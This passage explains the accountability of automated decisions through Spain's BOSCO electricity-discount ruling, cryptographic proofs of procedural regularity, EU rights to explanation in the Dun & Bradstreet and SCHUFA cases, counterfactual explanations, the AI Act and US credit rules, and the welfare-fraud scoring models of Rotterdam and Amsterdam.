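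The government's lawyers rightly argued that an applicant can challenge a refusal by showing that she meets the conditions in the decree, without proving that the program malfunctioned. Loomis had no such option, because no published rule fixed what his score should have been. But this option helps only applicants who know the rules well enough to suspect a mistake, and BOSCO gives them no reasons that they could check. Others may accept a wrong refusal and never complain. According to Civio, the judges also observed that an error in a program has a "multiplier effect", since it can deny the discount to thousands of people, while a clerk's mistake affects one.

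The Tribunal Supremo linked access to the code to public authorities' duty under Spanish law to give reasons for certain decisions, including automated ones. The judges wrote that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions lie in the parameters that determine its code, so reading the code is a way to check that the program follows the law. This works because BOSCO's code translates written rules. If BOSCO were a trained model, Civio would also have needed its weights.

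### Copyright in a program the state wrote

The government argued that it held the copyright in BOSCO and that anyone who obtained the code could replicate the program. Civio replied that Spanish law excludes regulations and official decisions from copyright, and that BOSCO was in substance such a text because it turned the regulations into a formula. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this argument and classed BOSCO as a computer program, which copyright protects. Civio had conceded this point at the hearing in July 2025.

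The government still lost on copyright, because under the transparency law a protected interest does not automatically block access. A refusal must be justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the authority must consider whether a stronger interest favours disclosure. The judges found only a risk of possible harm to the copyright. They added that copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment, a purpose that matters little when a public administration has written a program because the law required it to, for a public task and outside any market.

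They weighed this against the public's interest in knowing whether a program that allocates help to poor households follows the law. They also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs.

The reasoning about investment would not easily apply to a company's product such as COMPAS. The judges announced a general principle of "algorithmic transparency", which can mean access to an algorithm's main characteristics or to its source code, "to a greater or lesser extent". Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* presents the judgment as requiring transparency from any public algorithm that affects people's rights, but an agency that bought its software from a contractor can still argue that a description is enough.

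### Security as a ground for secrecy

The ministry's security objection was more serious. A senior official in charge of the computer systems warned that an attacker could search the code for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses the defenders don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix. The attacker might then read or alter applicants' records, which can include disability and status as a victim of gender violence, or get into the tax and social security databases connected to BOSCO. The official also mentioned phishing and the use of ministry computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

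The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried risks, because an appeal of this kind deals only with law. It could review the conclusions they drew from that finding, and it held that they had never weighed the risks against the interest in access. It also used the Centre's statement that disclosure aggravates the vulnerabilities of any application against the government. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify refusal, the state could refuse every request for source code, and the legislature had not given security such absolute force.

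The judges said that the code contains no applicants' data, that developers can generally foresee the risks and design against them, and that outside readers may find weaknesses early enough for the ministry to fix them. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, even though that program also handled sensitive matters.

BOSCO's own code may still have been unsafe to release. Programmers who assume that no outsider will read their code may leave passwords or careless database queries in it, and the Radar COVID code is not evidence of whether BOSCO's programmers did so. Civio answered that the code should not contain credentials for other systems. That is a sound design rule, but BOSCO's programmers may not have followed it. The ministry could have dealt with the danger by removing any passwords and fixing known faults before disclosure, or by releasing only the part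 that decides eligibility, which Civio had requested as a fallback. The lower courts refused to consider that request because it came late in the proceedings, and the government's lawyers maintained that the security and copyright objections applied to the whole program.

### What Civio won, and what it had received by 2026

The Tribunal Supremo upheld Civio's appeal on 11 September 2025 and found that supplying the source code was proper. The judgment's official summary attaches no condition to this. When discussing copyright, the judges mention precautions that could reduce the risk of unauthorised use: a ban on distributing the code or using it for other purposes without permission, a warning about liability, a signed undertaking or a duty of confidentiality. They introduce these with "for example", to show that a milder measure than refusal exists.

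Giving Civio access to the code is also different from publishing it. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, describes the judgment as obliging the state to give the foundation access, and Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Informe6 2025* (2025) describes it as declaring a right of access. If the ministry insisted on confidentiality, Civio could check the code, but an applicant refused the discount could not read it.

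By the end of August 2026, there was no public sign that the ministry had handed over the code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), written for a fund that supports Civio's follow-up work, mentions the order to release the code and Civio's plans to request algorithms from other agencies, but doesn't mention that the code was delivered. Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, says the ruling makes it possible to search for further errors. *News*, Civio's list of English announcements, had no entry later than November 2025. Nobody outside the government had reported finding anything in the code, so the only known errors are those Civio found without it.

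Even prompt delivery of the code might not have explained the early refusals. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use, and reported the errors to the government so they could be fixed. The rules have also changed, since the minimum living income dates only from 2020. The current code may therefore treat widows correctly and show no trace of the fault, in which case finding it would depend on whether the ministry has kept the old versions.

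### Is this the code that decided?

If the ministry published a file as BOSCO's source code, the file could be an older or tidied version, or it could lack decisive parts, as happened with X's published recommendation code. A refused applicant could run the file on her own details. If it granted her the discount, the ministry must have used other code or other data. If it refused her, the decision would be consistent with the published code, but a different program may have produced it. She also couldn't tell whether the ministry had used the same program for her neighbour's application.

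In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues proposed a way to check this without publishing the code. They wanted to establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. Their scheme uses two cryptographic tools.

The first tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left in public view. Before any applications arrive, the ministry takes the complete text of its program, f, adds a long random number r, and publishes

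C = H(f, r)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find another program and random number that give the same C, so the ministry cannot quietly replace the program later. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a likely program, hashing it and comparing the result with C.

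When an application arrives, the ministry runs the program on the applicant's data x and gets the result y = f(x). It commits to the data in the same way, with a fresh random number s:

D = H(x, s)

The applicant receives x and s, so that she can compute D herself and see exactly which data the ministry claims to have used.

The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a colour-blind friend and two balls that differ only in colour. He shows you the balls, hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If you could not see a difference, you would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ,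 but he has not learned what colour either one is.

For each decision the ministry would prove this statement:

There are f, r, x and s such that H(f, r) = C, H(x, s) = D and f(x) = y.

To do so, software converts every step of the calculation into equations, and the proof shows that the ministry holds values that satisfy all of them. Random challenges again leave a cheating ministry almost no chance of passing the check. In many modern systems a hash function generates these challenges, so the ministry can attach the proof to its decision as a file. Anyone with C, D, y and the file can check the proof without seeing the program or the applicant's income. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the decision itself, but BOSCO's rules amount to a few comparisons, so the workload would probably be manageable.

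A valid proof ties one result to one committed program and one set of data, regardless of which computer ran the program. If the commitment C appeared in the official gazette before the applications came in, and every proof refers to that same C, then the ministry applied the same rules to all these applicants and did not write them with a particular person in mind. The date is essential because the ministry could otherwise write the rules after seeing the applications, and there must be a single C because a ministry that had committed to ten programs could later choose the convenient one.

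### A valid proof of a wrong refusal

The scheme would not have helped the widow. If the committed program computes eligible = I, then refusing her is the program's correct output, and the ministry can prove it. Everyone else in her position would also be refused unlawfully and receive a valid proof that the program had produced the correct output.

Kroll and his colleagues do not claim that consistency makes a rule lawful. A court or supervisor can order the ministry to produce f and r, hash them to confirm that this is the committed program, and then examine it. The ministry can also keep the program secret and prove that it has a certain property, such as never refusing anyone for whom P is true. But someone must first think of the property to prove, and for BOSCO this means reading the decree closely enough to notice that a pensioner may qualify with an income above the limit.

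The proof also does not show that the input data are correct. If the social security record lists the widow's pension under the wrong type, x contains the mistake and f(x) is computed from it. She can see the entry and dispute it, which is more than BOSCO allowed.

The ministry has little need to keep f secret, since the law that BOSCO applies is public. If it published the code, the proofs would only have to hide the applicants' data. Civio could then look for mistakes in the code, and each applicant could check that the published code had produced her result. The version of the scheme that keeps the program secret suits authorities with a better reason for secrecy, such as a tax office that does not want evaders to know how it selects returns for audit.

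## An Austrian credit refusal and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated credit check had rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments to other businesses, had carried out the check. A household refused the Spanish electricity discount could argue from the published conditions, but no decree sets out who qualifies for a phone contract, so CK had to learn how the company had arrived at her score before she could contest the refusal.

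She could ask under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people find out what personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 regulates, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which also recounts the preceding years of dispute.

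### An order that produced nothing

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her the information. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more than it already had because of a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But if age, address and sex could each add between zero and ten points to a score, for example, she would still not know whether her address had earned ten points or none. In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not properly explained why it could not provide the information.

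That decision became final, but CK learned nothing more from it. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declared that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what exactly the company should hand over. He or she listed four things:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
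- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

With these, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company had described its rule truthfully. The Vienna judges had reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

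The case was referred to the CJEU in February 2022. The court suspended the proceedings until it had decided whether a company that only supplies scores is itself making decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

That question came from Germany in the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

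Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything under Article 15(1)(h). The lender might have to, but it generally could not, because it receives the score without the calculation.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA made that calculation automatically. The German court had also found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant. An agency therefore falls under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The agency may then produce the score only if a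 contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result.

An agency may still fall outside the rule if its customers weigh the score against payslips and an interview. It is hard to establish how far a particular official relied on a score. In the sentencing of Loomis, for example, the only evidence was the judge's own account. A lender's overall figures are better evidence. If they show that nearly every low score ends in a refusal, an employee's signature on the letters makes little difference.

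### What the company has to explain

In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The court based this on the right's purpose of helping people contest automated decisions under Article 22, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for those decisions.

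Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK might have had access to the whole calculation and still not have known why she failed. The complexity of a calculation does not excuse the company, since she must be able to understand which of her data it used. The phrase "equal weighting" is easy to understand but discloses almost nothing, and it did not fit the result. The judges therefore required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the assessment behind the refusal had come about and why it differed from the favourable one.

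A company can still also disclose its formula. For a short points score, the formula with a line of commentary on each term may be the clearest explanation.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must match the calculation that produced the output. A plausible account of some other calculation would break the law. But CK may not be able to tell the difference. The Vienna judges had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it, and the CJEU did not require that. It pointed out that she has a separate right to see her personal data, including the credit profile, and to check that they are correct. She can use that right to find a wrong address, but she needs something like the expert's list to find out whether the company has misdescribed its formula.

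### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then decides how much of it the applicant may see, and cannot reject her whole request just because the company claims secrecy. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so it would cover the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

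In Wisconsin, by contrast, neither the judges nor the defendant could see the COMPAS formula because Northpointe claimed it was secret. Under the European procedure, at least one person outside the company sees the material and can compare it with the company's explanation. That person must also be able to understand the material, and the Vienna judges needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

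### Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

The CJEU said it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the decision if all other inputs had stayed the same. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

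The applicant does not need to know how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help her understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change before she applies again. They believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, because the word appears only in its non-binding preamble, so they proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could provide voluntarily. The 2025 judgment superseded their reading of the law, but their method can still be used.

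To find a counterfactual, a computer reverses the roles in training: the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the input, looking for the altered data x′ that make this expression as small as possible:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model is f, the applicant's real data are x, and the desired output is y′. The squared term measures how far the model's output for the altered data is from y′, and d measures how much the data have changed. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term. The computer solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

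Suppose a lender uses this rule and approves applicants who score at least 5:

score = 2 × income in units of €10,000 − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with €30,000 and one missed payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the lender refuses her. Keep the missed payment fixed, let t be the extra income in units of €10,000, and count t itself as the distance. Her score becomes 3 + 2t and the target is 5, so the expression is

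λ·(2t − 2)² + t

which is smallest at t = 1 − 1/(8λ). With λ = 1, t is 0.875, which means an income of €38,750 and a score of 4.75, still a refusal. With λ = 10, the income is €39,875 and the score 4.975. As λ grows, the answer approaches €40,000, which gives exactly 5.

If the computer changes the missed payments instead, it reaches a score of 5 with a third of a missed payment, which is meaningless. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. The data recorded race only as 0 for white or 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and kept whichever answer was closer to the real data. In the loan example, the only permitted number of missed payments below one is zero, which gives a score of 6 and approval.

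The lender can therefore truthfully tell the applicant that she would have succeeded with an income of €40,000, or that she would have succeeded without the missed payment.

### Choosing between true explanations

Someone has to choose which of these statements she gets. "The smallest change" does not settle it, because €10,000 and one missed payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input and adding up the results:

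d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between people's values for that input and the input's median. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which shortens the explanation.

If the median absolute deviation of income is €10,000, the income change has a distance of 1. But if more than half of all applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation of missed payments is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The lender must then pick a scale, and the applicant's explanation would depend on this technical setting, which has nothing to do with her. On a scale of two payments, removing one missed payment has a distance of 0.5 and is the closest change. On a scale of half a payment, it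 has a distance of 2, and the income change is closer.

The effect was large in the law-school network, which had 941 weights. For one white student, the researchers looked for changes that would raise the predicted grade to the average:

| Measure of distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
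| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally end at about 4, so nobody could achieve 8.4. The search selected that figure because, without scaling, a point of grade average counts the same as a point in the exam. Raising the grade average by 5.7 and the exam result by 2.3 gives a squared distance of about 38, while raising the exam result alone by 16.6 gives about 276.

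The most useful explanation also depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. She can aim for an income of €40,000, but she cannot undo a payment she really missed. If the entry is a mistake, she needs the statement about the missed payment, because it shows that this entry alone decided the refusal. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with a wrong entry on his COMPAS form, lacked this evidence. If the lender mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but the mistake stays on file.

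Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual can be too narrow and recommend giving several different ones. This works well with two inputs, but with dozens, a great many combinations would change the result. The company still chooses which few the applicant sees, and it has little reason to choose the ones she could dispute. Feature attribution would at least give every input a number, though it also requires choices.

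A single counterfactual may also not meet the requirements of the 2025 judgment. The CJEU left it to the Vienna judges to decide whether such information would be enough, but it held that a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. If a letter mentions only €40,000, she would not learn from it that the company also used the missed payment.

### What counterfactuals leave out

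For two black students in the law-school data, the smallest changes that would have given them an average prediction included changing their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that an explanation that doesn't mention race does not show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the ways a result depends on the data. They think statistics on large numbers of decisions are better for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

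A counterfactual can also make an unlawful rule look lawful. If BOSCO, the Spanish discount program, tested only income, the refused widow could truthfully have been told that she would have qualified with a lower income, which sounds like a correct application of the rules. If she drew the minimum pension, the fault was that her pension should have affected the result but didn't. A counterfactual cannot reveal this fault because it describes only changes that would have altered the result.

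Another objection is that counterfactuals assume everything else stays the same. An applicant who changes jobs to earn €40,000 may lose points if the lender also scores time with the current employer. Wachter and colleagues reply that an accurate model of how people's circumstances affect one another would be very hard to build and to explain to applicants. They add that finding errors in the data does not require such a model, since a typing mistake in one field can reasonably be treated as independent of the others. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check records, but it is weaker when they are used as advice. The advice also becomes outdated when the lender changes its rule. If the cut-off rises from 5 to 6, the applicant needs €45,000.

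The smallest change that alters an image's classification is often a scattering of pixel differences too small to see. A person learns nothing useful from this, and the altered image may not resemble anything a camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

Companies may like counterfactuals because they reveal less than a formula does, but exact ones still reveal a good deal. Suppose an applicant with one missed payment learns that she would have needed an income of €40,000, and a friend with two learns that he would have needed €55,000. By comparing letters, they can work out that the lender treats a missed payment like €15,000 less income, which gives them the ratio of the two weights. A company could prevent this by giving rounder figures, but applicants would then know less precisely what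 would have changed the result.

Applicants also have to take the company's word that the altered data would have led to approval. With the cryptographic scheme of Kroll and his colleagues, a lender that had committed to its program in advance could prove this without publishing the program.

### Article 86 of the AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, gives its present wording. The right applies when a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, takes a decision based on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the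 system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems includes those used to assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

Article 86 can apply even when a decision is not solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered a score and then decided for himself. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. The deployer has the duty to explain, which may raise the same difficulty as in the SCHUFA case. A bank can explain what part a purchased score played in its decision, but it may not know what went into the score.

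In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't change the wording of Article 86, but it postpones the main rules for the listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. A claim under Article 86 before then looks weak, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lawyer could still argue that the right to an explanation already exists, since Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

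Systems already in use by that date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could stay outside Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old scoring system unchanged.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Whether a person or a program made the decision, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

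The official interpretation of Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the example, it could write "income" and "missed payments". Unlike someone who receives a single counterfactual, the applicant would learn about both factors, but she would not learn that €10,000 more would have been enough.

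If a lender gives only the most important reasons, it again has to choose a method for ranking them, and the interpretation allows more than one. The lender may compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. If those applicants average 7 points for income and −1.5 for missed payments, her 6 and −3 fall short by 1 and 1.5, so missed payments come first. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants. If they average 9 and −2, she falls short by 3 and 1, so income comes first.

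## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank some 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules. Unlike a lender's points score, the model did not let anyone read off how much each factor had contributed to a person's result. Each year the city investigated roughly the thousand people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others reportedly had inspectors come to their homes, go through their laundry and count their toothbrushes. A household could lose its benefit over small errors.

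The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, and the city took over development in 2018. In March 2023 the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an examination of the model. Their reporters had access to the model itself, whereas the researchers who studied COMPAS had to infer its formula from its scores.

### How the reporters got the model

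Lighthouse Reports sent more than a hundred public records requests to authorities in at least eight European countries. Rotterdam released the code that trained the model, a list of inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. But it did not release the trained model file, which contains the decision trees that the code produces. Without that file, nobody could calculate a score.

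Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), an account from the Lighthouse team, describes a year-long dispute over that file. Rotterdam argued that fraudsters could use it to game the system, and all the other countries relied on the same exemption. The reporters replied, as one could for COMPAS, that recipients cannot change most of the inputs, including age, the most influential one. Recipients could change some minor inputs, such as how often they emailed the city.

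City officials proposed compromises and then backed out. They had offered artificial training data, and also a computer in the city's basement on which the reporters could run tests but take away only totals. An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the file.

Rotterdam accidentally released the training data. The city had withheld the data on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with a chart for each input. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the page's source code contained the real records behind the charts, without names or postcodes. The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated, but did not include the investigators' findings.

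No other city matched this disclosure at the time, although Lighthouse Reports had contacted dozens. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that US agencies regularly refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained contracts for a fraud-scoring product called Fraudcaster that required the vendor to test it. When the group asked for the test results, agencies stonewalled or called them confidential.

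Welfare recipients in Rotterdam could use the GDPR to request their own data and score. The reporters encouraged people to do this, partly to find out whether the model had selected them. The city also chose people for investigation at random, after anonymous tips, and by theme, such as all men in one postcode area. The model might therefore have played no part in a given person's investigation.

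### How an ensemble of trees produces a score

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, a type of tree ensemble. It has 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions. In each tree, the answers about a person lead to an endpoint with a number. The model adds the 500 numbers and scales the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

Two invented trees are enough to show how this works:

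- Tree A: Has the person moved in the past two years? If not, −0.2. If so, +0.3 for someone with children and +0.1 for someone without.
- Tree B: Is the person a woman? If so, +0.2 with children and −0.1 without. If not, +0.2 for someone with money problems and −0.1 for someone without.

The following four people have all moved recently.

| Person | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with children, no money problems | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
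| Man with children, no money problems | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Woman without children, money problems | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Man without children, money problems | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 |

Being a woman adds 0.3 to the sum in the first pair and subtracts 0.3 in the second. The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), is a common way to scale the sums. It turns a sum of 0.5 into a score of 0.62 and a sum of 0.2 into a score of 0.55.

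Training builds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In the simplest version, suppose the trees so far give a score of 0.6 to a past case in which investigators found a breach. The correct score is 1, so the error is 0.4. The next tree groups cases with similar errors and adds a fraction of each group's average error, perhaps a tenth, to the scores in that group, which would raise this case to about 0.64. A late tree therefore corrects the combined result of hundreds of others and means little by itself.

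*rotterdam risk scores*, by the developer of a public interface to the model, shows one of the model's trees. The tree gives 0.0066 to a person who had a child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". Each step is easy to follow, but 499 other numbers also go into the person's score.

Rotterdam's model scores each person by following 500 decision-tree paths, so the reason for a high score is spread over all of them rather than found in one short path. The interface can print the conditions a person met along these paths. One printout lists well over a hundred, from roommates to outgoing phone calls, and ends with a score of 0.6661. It does not show how much each condition contributed, so a reader cannot tell which ones mattered. It also places the person in three city districts at once,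 which is impossible for a real resident, but the model still produced a score.

### Running the model on altered people

The reporters tested the model by comparing its scores rather than by reading its decision trees. They made two copies of the training records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran the model on both. Each person then had two scores that could differ only because of gender. The reporters counted a score as high-risk if it was above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores in the original records.

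Some inputs cannot sensibly be changed alone. For example, someone recorded as a parent must have at least one child. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 such dependencies and changed the linked inputs together.

| Change made to everyone's record | Result |
|---|---|
| From man to woman | 1.25 times as likely to be high-risk |
| From having passed the Dutch language requirement 720 days ago to not having passed it | More than 1.5 times as likely |
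| From strong to poor Dutch on all measures | About 2.2 times as likely |
| Across the range of ages tested | Average score between 0.45 for the oldest and 0.559 for the youngest |

These tests can separate the effect of one trait from the effects of others that go with it. Real parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed everyone's data to make them a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other traits partly hid the effect of gender. Women in the records scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02.

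The reporters also changed one invented person step by step. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of the WIRED story, starts with a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000. People ranked above 27,000 risk investigation. Changing him to a woman adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The result is "Sara", a struggling single mother ranked at about 28,700.

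The size of each step depends on the order of the changes. In the two invented trees, being a woman counts for more or less depending on whether the person has children, and the real model has many such combinations. The places are also estimates, because the reporters did not have the city's ranking. They instead generated 30,000 random scores with the mean and spread the city had given them.

The tests show how the model responded to its inputs, but not whether the people it flagged broke the rules more often than others. Rotterdam refused to release the outcomes needed to check this. Higher scores for young people could be justified if they did break the rules more often, but Rotterdam's model had little data on which to base those scores. Its training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

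About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with some 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients, so scores in the tests were higher than in real use. Some of the altered records probably described implausible people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and got mostly similar results.

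To trace one decision, someone would have to run the model on that recipient's own record, with and without each disputed entry, rather than average over thousands of altered records. The file makes this possible for the version used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so a person flagged in 2018 would need a different file.

By the time the reporters published, Rotterdam had stopped using the model. A companion story republished by the Pulitzer Center dates the pause to 2021, after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city told the reporters that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times without getting rid of the bias.

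### Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine

Amsterdam wanted to avoid this kind of failure with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019. It screened new welfare applications to pick out those that deserved investigation. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city complied at once. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published the story in 2025.

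According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Smart Check's 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. It too consists of many small trees built in sequence, but each tree may use only one input. Training cycles through the inputs many times, adding a small tree for assets, then one for addresses, and so on. Each tree corrects a little of the remaining error.

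Since all the trees for assets depend on nothing except assets, a computer can add them up into one table that gives the points for any level of assets. It does the same for every other input. The whole model then reduces to

sum = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where b is a constant and each f is a table that one can draw as a graph. The logistic curve turns the sum into a score. This is a points score in which the points for an input may rise, fall and rise again.

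Such a model cannot reproduce the pattern in the four invented people above, where the points for being a woman depend on whether she has children. It also could not flag an application when two records disagree, as the small neural network did. Designers can get round this by adding tables for selected pairs of inputs. A person can still inspect each table as a grid, but every added pair gives them more to check.

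In an invented example, b is −0.3 and an applicant gets 0.4 for her assets, 0.3 for having three addresses on file, −0.1 for an earlier benefit and nothing for her other inputs. The sum is 0.3 and the score is 0.57, just above the 0.56 at which Smart Check sent an application to investigators. If the applicant has only two addresses because a clerk entered one twice, and two addresses add nothing to the sum, the correct sum is 0 and the score is 0.50. She can then use four numbers to show that the mistake caused the flag.

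### The bias tests

The tables could not show whether Smart Check was fair to migrants, because nationality was not among the inputs. Any difference in treatment had to come through other inputs that vary with nationality, so the city needed data on real applicants to find it. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants.

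Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
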